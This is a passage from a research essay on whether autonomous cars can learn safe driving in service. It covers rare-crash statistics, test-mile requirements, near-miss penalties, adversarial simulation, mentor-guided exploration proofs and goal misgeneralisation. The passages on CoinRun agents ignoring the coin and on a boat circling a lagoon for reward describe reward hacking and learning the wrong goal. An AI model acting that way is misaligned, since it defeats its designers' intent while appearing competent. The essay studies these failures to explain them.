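Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) show the difficulty with rare crashes in a short calculation in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. Suppose a drive ends in an accident with probability p, for a return of −r, and otherwise has a return between −1 and 1. To keep the accident probability down to p, the designer must make the penalty r much larger than 1/p, or reckless driving can still have a higher expected return than careful driving. For a probability of one in a billion, their example, the penalty must be far more than a billion.

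Such a penalty makes the returns vary enormously. Their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is roughly

Var(return) ≈ p × r²

because an accident contributes r² with probability p, and everything else is negligible by comparison.

Take trips of 1 km, a crash probability of one in a million and a penalty of a million. (That probability is close to the American average for reported crashes.) Crashes then cost 10⁻⁶ × 10⁶ = 1 point per trip on average. The variance is 10⁻⁶ × 10¹² = 1,000,000, so the standard deviation is 1,000. Averaging over n trips divides the standard deviation by √n, and the result is the standard error, the typical size of the mistake in the estimated average. To get it down to 0.1, the agent needs

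1,000 / √n = 0.1, so n = 100,000,000 trips

If a car crashes about once in a million trips, 100 million trips contain about 100 crashes, and a count of 100 typically varies by about 10, or 10%. At 1 km per trip, a car that drives 20,000 km a year would take 5,000 years to make that many trips. After only a million trips, there is a 37% chance that the car has had no crash, in which case the expected harm from crashes, estimated from its own data, would be zero.

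Q-learning has a different form of the same problem. Suppose the estimated value of passing a truck at 50 km/h is 10 and the learning rate is 0.1. One collision with a penalty of a million lowers the estimate to about −100,000. If exploration then leads the car to pass 110 more trucks at that speed without incident, the estimate returns to within one point of 10. A much lower learning rate would average over more passes, but the agent would then need an enormous number of them to learn anything.

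Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also considered a standard way to reduce variance: subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the usual return, before each update. This doesn't help much here because the baseline is just as hard to estimate. If the chance of an accident on each drive is p, an agent has its first accident after 1/p drives on average, whatever the algorithm. They concluded that hard safety rules should stay outside the learning process.

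### How many miles would prove a car safe?

Testers face the same problem when they try to show that a finished car is safe. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, worked out how far a car would have to drive to match human drivers on deaths. If R is the probability of getting through one mile without a failure, the probability of getting through n miles is Rⁿ. A tester who wants confidence C that the true rate is no worse than this needs

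C = 1 − Rⁿ, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the probability R of driving one mile without a death was 0.9999999891. Autonomous cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (ln(0.05)/ln(R)) to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

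Even that assumes no deaths occur. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a tester would need to observe (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

A fleet of ten thousand cars driving at the same pace would cover 275 million miles in about six and a half weeks. But the inference assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes, as Strigini (2025) notes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list. A fleet running one frozen policy can meet the first condition. With in-vehicle learning, each car gradually becomes a different system, so the miles driven by the others become weaker evidence of its safety. A single car driving 12,000 miles a year would need about 23,000 years to cover the distance, and its policy would have to stay the same throughout.

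Less serious harm is much easier to measure. The same formula gives about 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. Near misses are even more common, which is the main attraction of learning from them.

### Near misses as a substitute

Developers were already using a kind of near miss in 2016. According to Kalra and Paddock, after a safety driver took over, developers would work out what the car would have done by itself and whether it would have crashed.

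The gain from a more frequent signal is easy to calculate. Suppose there are 1,000 near misses for every crash, and the designer replaces the penalty of a million for a crash with a penalty of 1,000 for a near miss. The average cost per trip is still 1 point, but the variance falls from 1,000,000 to 0.001 × 1,000² = 1,000. The agent now needs 100,000 trips instead of 100 million, so 5,000 years of driving become five. That is still a long time for one car to spend estimating a single number, though a fleet could do it in a day. (The ratio is invented.)

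The calculation assumes that the ratio of near misses to crashes is the same for every kind of hazard, which is probably false. A car that follows too closely may brake hard a thousand times before it hits anything. When a pedestrian steps out from behind a truck, the margin between a near miss and a collision is much smaller, so there may be only ten near misses per crash. At 1,000 points each, the agent would lose 10,000 points for those ten near misses, a hundredth of the intended penalty for a crash. It would learn to keep its distance from the car in front but learn much less about avoiding pedestrians hidden by trucks. A designer could set a separate penalty for each kind of hazard, but only after finding out the ratios, which requires data on crashes.

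And if the pedestrian waits unseen behind the truck, there is no near miss to record.

So the third premise is partly true. Common conflicts between road users who can see each other provide many survivable lessons, and a fleet can collect them quickly. The premise is weakest for hazards that go from no warning to a serious crash in a second or two.

### Simulators that concentrate on danger

Engineers can also make rare events common by simulating them. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) uses "curse of rarity" to mean that dangerous events are both rare and scattered through a huge space of possible traffic situations. But an ordinary simulator has the same problem as the road, because most of what it generates is uneventful.

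The best-known attempt to solve this problem is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023). The team trained a neural network to control the eight vehicles nearest to the car under test, rather than the car itself. The network earned 20 points whenever that car crashed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it made no progress. The team then deleted every step at which a crash was not realistically possible within a short time, such as one second, and joined up the remaining steps. This removed 99.3% of the data, including every step of 80.5% of the drives, and the network began to learn. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, gives a driver running a red light as an example of the moments that were kept.

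Traffic that attacks the car produces far too many crashes, so the team had to correct for that. In their main test, on 400-metre stretches of a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 drives, compared with 1.58 in every 10 million in normal traffic. They multiplied each crash by

weight = probability of the other vehicles' manoeuvres in normal traffic / probability of the same manoeuvres in the simulator

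The weights average about 1/20,000, and the corrected crash rate matches the normal one. With this method, 91,000 simulated drives gave a precision that would otherwise have taken 190 million. The team also drove a real car on two test tracks while its software responded to simulated traffic. Across their experiments, testing was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

This solves most of the variance problem for the hazards it covers. But the filter has to keep the moment when the agent makes its mistake. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs more than two seconds to stop, so when a collision with a hidden pedestrian is one second away, the mistake has already happened. A filter with a longer window would include the mistake, but it would also keep more uneventful data.

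The correction also depends on knowing how people normally behave. If the model of normal traffic never has a child run out from behind a truck, no weighting can add that event. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* describes a simulator that passed a demanding test of how well it matched real traffic. At one roundabout, the simulated traffic had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 in reality, and it also reproduced the mix of crash types and severities in five years of police reports. But that roundabout has about a hundred times as many crashes per kilometre as the American average, and most streets have too few crashes to check a simulator against.

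Newer methods use the same idea to train the driving policy itself. In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) train the driving agent against an adversary that disturbs it. The adversary's disturbances are limited, so it does best by saving them for moments when they can cause a collision. The driving agent also has to make reasonable progress, which discourages it from responding to the threat by driving very slowly everywhere.

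*Mining the Long Tail* (2025) looks for critical moments in recordings of human driving. One of its methods counts how often experts accelerate, brake and turn by each amount, and treats a scene as important if it contains a very unusual action. This method will find a driver swerving around a fallen ladder, but it is likely to overlook one who slows gently from 50 to 35 km/h beside a truck, because slowing gently is very common.

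Self-play can expose a policy to dangerous situations without an adversary or recordings of danger. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, the traffic changes as the policy improves and keeps producing conflicts that are rare in human driving. The policy then learned to use realistic camera images. In a photorealistic simulator, it averaged 38.5 on a combined driving score, slightly better than the 35.7 of the same network trained on human driving. But on scenes rated "extreme", it scored 21.6, while the network trained on human driving scored 32.5. More practice with conflicts did not give it an advantage in the hardest scenes, although the gap may be due as much to how it interprets images as to how it drives.

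In all of these methods, the policy learns before the car is on the road. They make it more plausible that the policy will be safe at release, but they do so by replacing the car's own experience with experience that engineers have selected.

### Why a thorough explorer destroys itself

A simulated car can be reset after it hits a pedestrian. Much of reinforcement learning theory similarly assumes that an agent can recover from every mistake, because it can get from any state to any other. This assumption is called ergodicity. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, asked what happens without ergodicity to an agent designed to become optimal eventually.

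The learner they study is *asymptotically optimal*, which means that in every computable environment (any world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate), its expected future reward approaches the best possible from its current situation. This standard is lenient in one respect, because an agent that has driven into a ravine can still meet it by doing as well as possible from there.

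They prove that such an agent will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or incapacitated. They call an agent incapacitated if, from some point on, it never again has a recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. A car locked in a garage for good would count.

The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. If it passed parked trucks at 120 km/h three times and then never again, it could not distinguish our world from one that is identical except that a fourth such pass brings the maximum reward forever. This second world is absurd, but it is computable, and the agent's experience would be the same in both because it never makes the fourth pass. In the second world, the agent would miss the maximum reward at every truck it meets, so it would not approach the best possible result, which contradicts the guarantee. The same reasoning applies however many passes it has made,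 so the agent must keep passing trucks at 120 km/h for as long as it keeps meeting them.

If every such pass has at least a 1% chance of destroying the car, the chance of surviving 500 of them is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, and it shrinks towards zero as the passes continue.

The result depends on two assumptions. The first, which Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven", is that no course of action in the real world gives near-maximal reward forever. An agent that had found such a course could stop exploring. This assumption is mild, and the result holds for the known asymptotically optimal agents even without it. The second is that the agent cannot rule out any computable world in advance. This is much less reasonable for a car, whose designers can be quite sure that driving into a truck will not lead to near-maximal reward forever.

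The theorem shows that an agent cannot learn the best behaviour in an arbitrary dangerous world by exploring, however clever its algorithm is. It has to leave some things untried, and its reasons for avoiding them must come from something other than trying them. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough up, which he never found out because he never tried. The theorem therefore doesn't predict that cars which learn in service will wreck themselves. The driving agents in the experiments so far had no guarantee of finding the best behaviour in every such world.

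An agent with sensible prior beliefs can behave like that child. Cohen and colleagues give the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent that assigns a prior probability to every computable world and maximises expected reward. AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, and it may stop exploring because another attempt is too unlikely to bring more reward. Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable. The agent's safety then depends on its prior, which for a driving agent would have to come from its designers, its demonstrations or its practice in a simulator.

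Another approach on their list is to explore only where the agent can probably get back to where it was. This seems to suit driving, because a car can usually try a lower speed without much risk and does not have to try a higher one, but the rarity of collisions again makes it hard to learn from the results. If the car passes trucks at 35 km/h instead of 50 for a month, it learns exactly how much time it lost. The benefit is a lower risk of collision, but a collision would probably not have happened that month anyway, so the experiment will almost always seem to show that slowing down was a waste of time.

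### Letting a mentor do the exploring

An agent that cannot safely find out what is dangerous can ask someone who already has a good idea of it. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that leaves all its exploration to a mentor, who may be a person or another trusted agent. At each step, Mentee calculates how much it expects to learn from watching the mentor for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action that looks best on its current evidence.

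They proved that the probability of handing over to the mentor falls to zero, and that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's. The probability falls to zero because the agent starts with finite uncertainty. If it kept expecting to learn a good deal, it would have to learn an infinite amount in total.

In a test on a grid of 100 squares, a fifth of the squares were likely to be traps that took away 30 points per step forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise wandered at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps and earned more than the mentor. It also beat three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. But the guarantee covers only exploration. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee can still take a disastrous action when it overestimates how well informed it is.

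### When can asking for help prevent catastrophe?

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, set a stricter target. They measure an agent by its chance of getting through its whole life without a catastrophe, by which they mean any irreparable harm. That chance is a product. A car with a 99.99% chance of surviving each trip has only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 trips. The agent's regret is the gap between the mentor's chance and its own:

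regret = (m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T) − (a₁ × a₂ × … × a_T)

Here T is the number of steps, m_t is the probability that step t passes without catastrophe if the mentor chooses the action, and a_t is the same probability if the agent chooses. Learning-theory results usually require only that the average regret per step goes to zero, which allows any number of disasters as long as they become less frequent. Plaut and colleagues want total regret to go to zero as T grows. They also want the agent to become self-sufficient, so that the share of steps on which it asks for help goes to zero.

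The agent needs some way to apply a mentor's answer to more than one situation. One way is to assume *local generalisation*, which means that if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one, with a loss of safety of at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

Plaut and colleagues prove that this assumption is not enough. In the worst case, an agent that asks for help on a share of steps that shrinks towards zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor is perfectly safe. For example, suppose every situation is a number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section one of two actions is right, and the agent cannot work out the right action in one section from the answer in another. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps will have no answer for at least 90%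 of the sections and will have to guess in them, so it will be wrong on about 45% of its steps. If L is 1, each wrong action adds an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but 450,000 of them leave the agent with about one chance in 77,000 of avoiding catastrophe.

The solution is to assume that the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. For example, the mentor might slow down whenever less than x metres of pavement are visible beyond a parked vehicle. Only x is unknown, and the agent can estimate it closely from a modest number of the mentor's answers. Theorists measure this simplicity by the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the candidate policies could give every possible combination of answers. The visibility rule has a VC dimension of 1, because no value of x makes the car slow down when 10 metres are visible but not when 5 are. If the mentor could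 have an unrelated rule for every street, the dimension would be as large as the number of streets.

Plaut and colleagues prove that if this dimension is finite, and situations do not bunch too tightly in any small region, then total regret and the rate of asking both go to zero. (A stricter measure of simplicity, the Littlestone dimension, removes the condition about bunching.) The algorithm has four parts:

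1. Keep a list of candidate policies, each with a weight, and draw one at random according to the weights.
2. Every so often, ask the mentor anyway, and reduce the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer.
3. Before acting, look for a similar situation in which the mentor chose the action that the drawn policy now proposes. If there is none within a set distance, ask the mentor and follow the answer.
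4. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

The weights limit how often the agent is wrong, and the check for familiarity limits how much harm each error can do. A car that had seen its mentor pass an open driveway at 50 km/h would ask the mentor what to do beside a truck, because the two situations are too different. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers, so it never has to observe a crash, a near miss or any reward.

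### The 2025 extension

A car can avoid catastrophe by never leaving its parking space, so a useful agent must also earn reward. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to such agents, in worlds with infinitely many states and no second attempts.

A problem called "Heaven or Hell" illustrates the difficulty. One action leads to Heaven, where reward is high forever, and another leads to Hell, where it is low forever. The agent has no information about which is which. Many earlier guarantees avoid the problem by measuring the agent's performance only from its present position, so an agent that has gone to Hell counts as a success. The new guarantee starts the agent and the mentor from the same place and compares their total rewards. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret,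 which is the gap between those totals, grows at every step.

Under this definition, the average gap between the reward earned by the same kind of algorithm and the mentor's reward shrinks toward zero, as does the rate at which the algorithm asks for help. The proof shows that any method that reliably keeps the total risk of catastrophe low must stay close to the mentor in the states it reaches as well as the actions it takes. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for an infinite number of states.

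The share of steps on which the agent asks for help may fall slowly. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on questions after T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Leaving out constant factors, after a billion steps (about three years of non-stop driving at ten decisions a second) the bound is equivalent to asking on 0.6% of steps for n = 1, 39% for n = 10 and 90% for n = 100. Traffic takes far more than ten numbers to describe. These are worst-case bounds, and Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of demonstrations would improve them considerably, since the mentor would no longer have to cover everything by answering questions.

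### What a car would need

To meet the assumptions, a car would need a mentor who is almost always safe and always available. The theory also assumes that the mentor answers before the agent acts. At 50 km/h, a car covers 69 metres in the five seconds that a remote operator might need to understand a scene, so it would have to slow down or stop while it waited. The mentor must also follow a fixed policy, which human drivers do not.

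The agent would also need a reliable way to recognise unfamiliar situations. The guarantee assumes that it can measure distances between situations perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and no such detector exists. *Vehicle-Conditional Split-Conformal Calibration for Risk-Budgeted Sub-Second Proxy-Triggered Vehicle Instability Warnings*, published in April 2026, reports that researchers have calibrated imperfect detectors to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, which limits how often the car requests help it doesn't need. Missed alarms are the dangerous error, however, and the same article describes the evaluation of rare failures as fundamentally limited by the number of examples.

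The theory also assumes that the agent observes the whole state, which no car does. This is less of a problem at the parked truck, because the mentor cannot see behind it either and slows down because the truck is there. The agent can learn that rule from a few answers, without anyone having to step into the road. It is more of a problem when the mentor notices something the sensors miss, such as a ball rolling under the truck. Two situations that call for different actions then look identical to the agent, and it has no reason to ask.

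Finally, the agent needs a known set of candidate policies that includes the mentor's. A very large neural network might provide one, but the agent may need to ask more questions as the set grows. The present algorithm also has to go through a list of candidates, which would be impossibly long for such a network. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

All this makes a good case that an agent can learn to avoid irreversible harm with help, and that it may need less help over time, but not that it can learn alone. The third premise relies on the agent learning from its own narrow escapes, which the agent in these proofs does not do. Plaut and colleagues list learning of this kind, without a mentor, as future work. Their example is someone who survives serious food poisoning and is more careful with food afterwards.

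## Why does safe behaviour learned in one setting fail in another?

A car that has a near miss beside a delivery truck on a shopping street could learn to slow down for blocked views, for delivery trucks or for shopping streets, just as a person who falls ill after eating oysters might give up oysters, all seafood or only that restaurant. In each case, the experience fits all three lessons, and only later behaviour can show which one was learned. The fourth premise of the argument for unaided learning is that the lesson carries over to new situations, which requires the car to have learned the right one.

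A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets later. A new town, snowfall or a dirty sensor can cause one. Learning can also cause one, because each update to the policy changes how the agent drives and therefore which situations it meets.

Suppose the car moves to a new town and comes up behind another parked truck. Its safe behaviour can break down in three ways:

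- It loses its skill. The street looks unfamiliar, and the car brakes late or drifts across the lane.
- It keeps its skill but pursues the wrong goal. It passes the truck smoothly at 50 km/h because it only ever learned to slow down on shopping streets.
- It drives as well as it did before, but other road users behave differently. Pedestrians here may expect cars to stop for them.

Testers will soon notice a car that weaves. A car with the wrong goal can look like an excellent driver until somebody steps out.

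Safe behaviour learned in one scene carries over to similar ones, as the DRARL experiments showed with a handful of reconstructed takeovers. Transfer is difficult when scenes differ in ways the training never covered.

### A mistake that repeats for ever

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh et al., 2021) showed that limited training makes a problem partially observable even for an agent with perfect sensors. The agent may see everything around it and still not know which of several possible environments it is in, because all of them are consistent with its training.

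One demonstration is a guessing game. The agent sees an image and guesses what it shows until it is right, with a penalty for each wrong guess. In training it learns the answer to every image, so the best policy is to name that answer at once. Given a new image, it names the most likely answer. If that is wrong, the agent repeats it because the image has not changed. Working through the other answers by elimination would do better, but training never rewards this because the first guess is always right on images the agent has learned.

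The same thing could happen at a traffic light that turns green only when a sensor in the road detects a waiting car. In the training towns, the road markings showed whether the sensor was at the stop line or three metres behind it, and the agent always stopped in the right place. In a new town the markings are ambiguous. There is a 70% chance that the sensor is at the line and a 30% chance that it is further back, and each attempt takes a minute. (The numbers are invented.)

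| Policy | Time to get a green light |
|---|---|
| Always stop at the line | one minute with probability 0.7, never with probability 0.3 |
| Choose at random each minute, with a 60% chance of the line | 0.7 / 0.6 + 0.3 / 0.4 ≈ 1.9 minutes on average |
| Try the line first, then further back | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3 minutes on average |

Always choosing the most likely place worked perfectly in training, but it is the worst of the three policies here. Choosing at random does better, and a policy with memory of its last attempt does best.

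This result partly supports the argument for learning after deployment. A frozen policy without memory could wait at that light all night, whereas a car that learned from the first failed minute, or just remembered it, would move. But elimination works here because a wrong guess is obvious and wastes only a minute.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example of an agent that keeps its skill but pursues the wrong goal comes from the video game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to run from the left of a level, past enemies and obstacles, to a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. A program generated the levels, so the agent could not memorise them, but the coin was always at the right-hand end.

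The team then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, and the agent had learned the easier of the two.

The agent's estimate of future reward was also wrong, in a different way. The estimate was high near the end wall, and the coin's presence there hardly changed it. When the team made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it reached it, leaving the place with the highest estimate, so an engineer who inspected only the estimates would have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

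A wrong reward function can produce similar behaviour for a different reason. The boat that circled in a lagoon scored well because its reward function did not match what the designers wanted. In CoinRun, the reward function was correct, and the agent scored badly once the coin had moved.

The difference affects whether a car can correct unsafe behaviour by continuing to learn. More experience will not correct a boat that already gets a high score for circling. An agent that runs past the coin loses reward every time, so further learning could correct it, as long as it often meets situations in which the two goals call for different actions.

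### How often must the two goals come apart?

In CoinRun, randomising the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out why the share matters. Scale all returns to lie between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of training situations in which the wrong goal leads to different behaviour from the right one. An agent that pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 in each of those situations and nothing in the rest, so its average return is at most α below the best. Real training stops somewhere short of the best policy, within a margin ε. If

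α ≤ ε

then an agent with entirely the wrong goal can pass as fully trained.

In tests with a simulated mouse, ordinary training on randomly generated mazes failed in two tasks unless about 10% of the mazes distinguished the right goal from the wrong one. In a third task, about 1% was enough.

The share of situations that reveal a wrong goal is probably far smaller at parked trucks. If somebody steps out on one pass in 100,000, these situations are a thousand times rarer than that 1%. A bigger crash penalty does not help, because scaling the returns back to between 0 and 1 shrinks everything else, and the training error still has to be below one part in 100,000. A car's own experience will therefore correct a wrong goal that shows up every day, such as stopping in the wrong place at lights, much more readily than one that shows up once in many years.

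The wrong goals that agents learn also follow patterns. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find a coloured shape in a maze, most of them in two stages with different targets. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score per object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often. The agents had coherent preferences even about objects they had never had to compare in training.

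Those preferences depended on the order of training. Agents often still valued features they had learned to value in the first stage after the second, even if the second target lacked them. When the two targets shared a feature, the agent valued it more and learned less about the new features. If a car learns in the same way and already slows for trucks, a near miss near a truck beside a hedge may make it more careful about trucks but teach it little about hedges.

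Predicting which feature an agent will pick up is harder. Brown and Young's agents usually relied more on shape than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Brown and Young did predict their agents' preferences quite accurately from the training history, using a simple model of how each feature gains value. That result so far covers only small mazes, and the driving tests below do not distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of skill.

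### Driving agents away from home

The simplest driving test changes only the roads. In *CORAL*, Saleem and Kim (2026) trained an agent in one town of the CARLA simulator and tested it in seven others, on routes of 100 to 150 metres. The agent reached the goal in 99% of drives in the training town. In the other towns, it reached the goal in 68% to 98% of drives and collided in up to 25%. The routes had no other traffic, so these were failures of basic driving skill on roads of an unfamiliar shape.

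Performance can drop much more in traffic. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) describes agents whose reward comes partly from a model that interprets camera images. Three methods trained in one CARLA town completed 40% to 57% of drives on new routes there, but averaged 6% to 14% in four unfamiliar towns.

Uddin, Raza and colleagues (2026) reported better results in *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained their agent at night in heavy rain and fog. It completed 91% of drives in the town where it trained and 100% in an unfamiliar second town, with no recorded collisions in either. It did worse in a third town, where, after adapting to a little local data, it completed 85% of drives and had 0.005 collisions per kilometre, or one every 200 km.

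Safe behaviour can fail when the surrounding traffic changes. In the SAGE experiments, the standard agent's collision rate doubled when the surrounding vehicles drove more dangerously. *DiDrive* (2026) tested crowded traffic by placing policies trained only on recorded driving among 60 other vehicles. One method completed 33% of its drives, while the new method completed 85%.

Shifts can also compound, and tests that change one thing at a time would miss this. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that denser traffic did not significantly harm any tested agent when disturbances to the agents' inputs were very small. With larger disturbances, three standard agents did worse in dense traffic than in light traffic. As the disturbances grew further, a fourth agent's success rate in dense traffic fell from about 80% to below 10%.

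### Do collisions increase more than failures?

Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) provide the most useful comparison of safety and success, in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*. They replayed 5,000 training scenes from Waymo's recordings and 5,000 from nuPlan's Boston recordings in a simulator with traffic that reacted to the car. They trained agents with five methods for constrained decision processes, each with and without an added safety prediction. A crash added 2 to the total that these methods try to keep within a limit, and so did leaving the road. They then tested every agent on 1,000 new scenes from each source.

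Averaged over the ten agents, the results are:

| Training scenes | Test scenes | Drives completed | Average cost per drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Waymo | 85% | 1.7 |
| nuPlan | Waymo | 72% | 3.4 |
| nuPlan | nuPlan | 75% | 2.6 |
| Waymo | nuPlan | 68% | 3.2 |

On average, the visitors' safety and success worsened by similar proportions. On the Waymo scenes, their cost was twice as high, and the rate of uncompleted drives nearly doubled, from 15% to 28%. On the nuPlan scenes, both rose by about a quarter. Success on the Waymo scenes fell by 13 percentage points, but that figure can't be compared directly with a doubling of cost because one is a difference and the other is a ratio.

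Results varied widely between agents. The OnCRPO agent trained on nuPlan completed 90% of the Waymo drives, against 82% for the one trained on Waymo, but its cost was 7.6 against 2.6. It left the road less often, so the extra cost presumably came from collisions. It seems to have kept its ability to reach the destination but not its ability to drive safely. Another agent tested outside its training dataset completed only 60% of drives, against 90% for the agent trained on the test dataset, at slightly lower cost. A developer who compared the two transferred agents only by completion rate would have chosen the OnCRPO agent, which was the more dangerous.

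Some agents fail by hardly moving. In *DriveVLM-RL*, one competing agent had few collisions in training but covered only about four metres per drive on new routes. It was fairly safe but useless for transport. Another agent's average collision speed rose from below 0.01 km/h at the end of training to about 10 km/h on new routes, so evaluations also need to measure collision severity separately.

### More varied training

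If an agent fails because its training left something out, training it on a wider range of situations should help, and Keswani and Bhattacharyya found some support for this. The Waymo scenes had more vehicles, more junctions and longer routes than the nuPlan scenes, and agents trained on Waymo generally coped better with switching datasets than agents trained on nuPlan. In one case, using the method CPO with the added safety prediction, the agent trained on Waymo even did better on nuPlan than the agent trained there. It completed 83% of the nuPlan drives at a cost of 0.9, compared with 78% at a cost of 1.3.

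Varied training data helps only if the feature that matters also varies. CoinRun's levels were already highly varied, except in the position of the coin. Similarly, a car trained on data showing a million parked trucks in a hundred cities will not learn to slow down for blocked views if pedestrians in the data step out only on shopping streets.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore had a second program choose the training situations. It looks for situations in which the agent has high *regret*:

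regret = best possible return in this situation − the agent's return in it

If the mouse has learned to run to the corner, its regret is zero when the cheese is there and high when the cheese is elsewhere. The program keeps giving it mazes with the cheese elsewhere until it learns to look for the cheese. The team proved that, in any situation the program can choose, an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum cannot fail badly by pursuing the wrong goal.

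In the experiments, the best version worked even when only one maze in 100,000 distinguished the two goals, which is as rare as the pedestrian in the truck example. But it relied on an algorithm that calculated the best possible return for each maze exactly, which nobody can do for a street full of people. When the program had to estimate that return from the agent's own attempts, it sometimes chose badly, and in one task it did worse than ordinary random training. The method also needs a correct reward in the rare situations and a simulator that can produce them. This training has to happen before release, because the situations a car meets in service can't be chosen.

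Engineers can also train against the worst traffic in a chosen set:

choose π to maximise the smallest expected return over all P in the set

Here P is the rule by which the world, including other drivers, responds to the car. The guarantee covers only the versions of P in the set, and a very broad set makes the car overly cautious. Xu and colleagues report that policies become less cautious when the designer also has some information about how likely each version is.

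### Larger scale

Training on a huge scale improves skill. The Gigaflow policy was trained only with copies of itself, yet it beat specialist policies on benchmarks built from recorded human traffic. This transfer suggests that many failures in small experiments come from too little training.

The evidence that scale corrects wrong goals is weaker. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained the mouse for substantially longer in one task, but this made it only slightly less likely to learn the wrong goal. More training reduces the error margin ε, but ε has to fall below the share of situations that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one, and for rare hazards that share is tiny. If a simulator contains no hidden pedestrians, making it larger leaves that share at zero.

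### Uncertainty as a warning sign

An agent that could detect when a situation was unfamiliar could slow down or hand over control. The usual method is to train several networks on different samples of the same data and measure how much their outputs differ. They should differ more in situations where the training data is scarce.

*Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2023) uses ten networks to estimate an agent's uncertainty as it turns left across traffic in the CARLA simulator. Whenever the networks' estimates gave too little support for the learned action, a conventional planner took over. The combined system always did at least as well as the planner, and its success rate rose from 67% to 95% as the agent gathered data.

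The warning itself was less clear-cut. The team showed the networks' disagreement, measured as a variance, for three cases:

| Times the case had come up in training | Variance of the ten estimates |
|---|---|
| 431 | 0.005 |
| 38 | 0.013 |
| 0 | 0.017 |

The ranking is right, but a case the agent had never met looks only slightly stranger than one it had trained on 38 times. A threshold low enough to flag the new case would often flag the other one too. Zhou and colleagues also counted how often each situation had come up in training, and used the planner when the count was too low. Counting is practical at a single junction, where a few numbers are enough to describe the scene, but much harder in a city.

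Disagreement between networks is even less reliable for detecting wrong goals. If ten networks all train on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, all ten may learn to go right, and they will then agree wherever the coin is. Similarly, a car that has passed thousands of parked trucks without incident may have low uncertainty about another one on a quiet street, even when its behaviour there is wrong.

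Keswani and Bhattacharyya instead train a separate network to predict how many steps remain before the next crash or departure from the road, up to 60 steps ahead, and give this estimate to the policy as an extra input. The prediction helped greatly against sensor noise. When the team added random errors to the simulated laser scanner, the average cost of the plain CPO agent rose from about 2 to more than 10, while that of the agent with the prediction stayed below 3. The benefit was less reliable in unfamiliar scenes, where the cost was lower in six of ten comparisons and higher in the other four. The network learns from past violations, so it has little basis for predicting a kind of crash that is missing from its data.

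### Adapting on the road

A car's early mistakes in a new town may be acceptable if it then adapts. Uddin and colleagues prepared their agent to adapt from a small amount of new data. In the third town, the success rate rose from 72% for the weakest of three versions to 85% for the full method, and collisions fell from 0.007 to 0.005 per kilometre. Adaptation improved both results, but it took place in a simulator, where collisions during adaptation harmed nobody.

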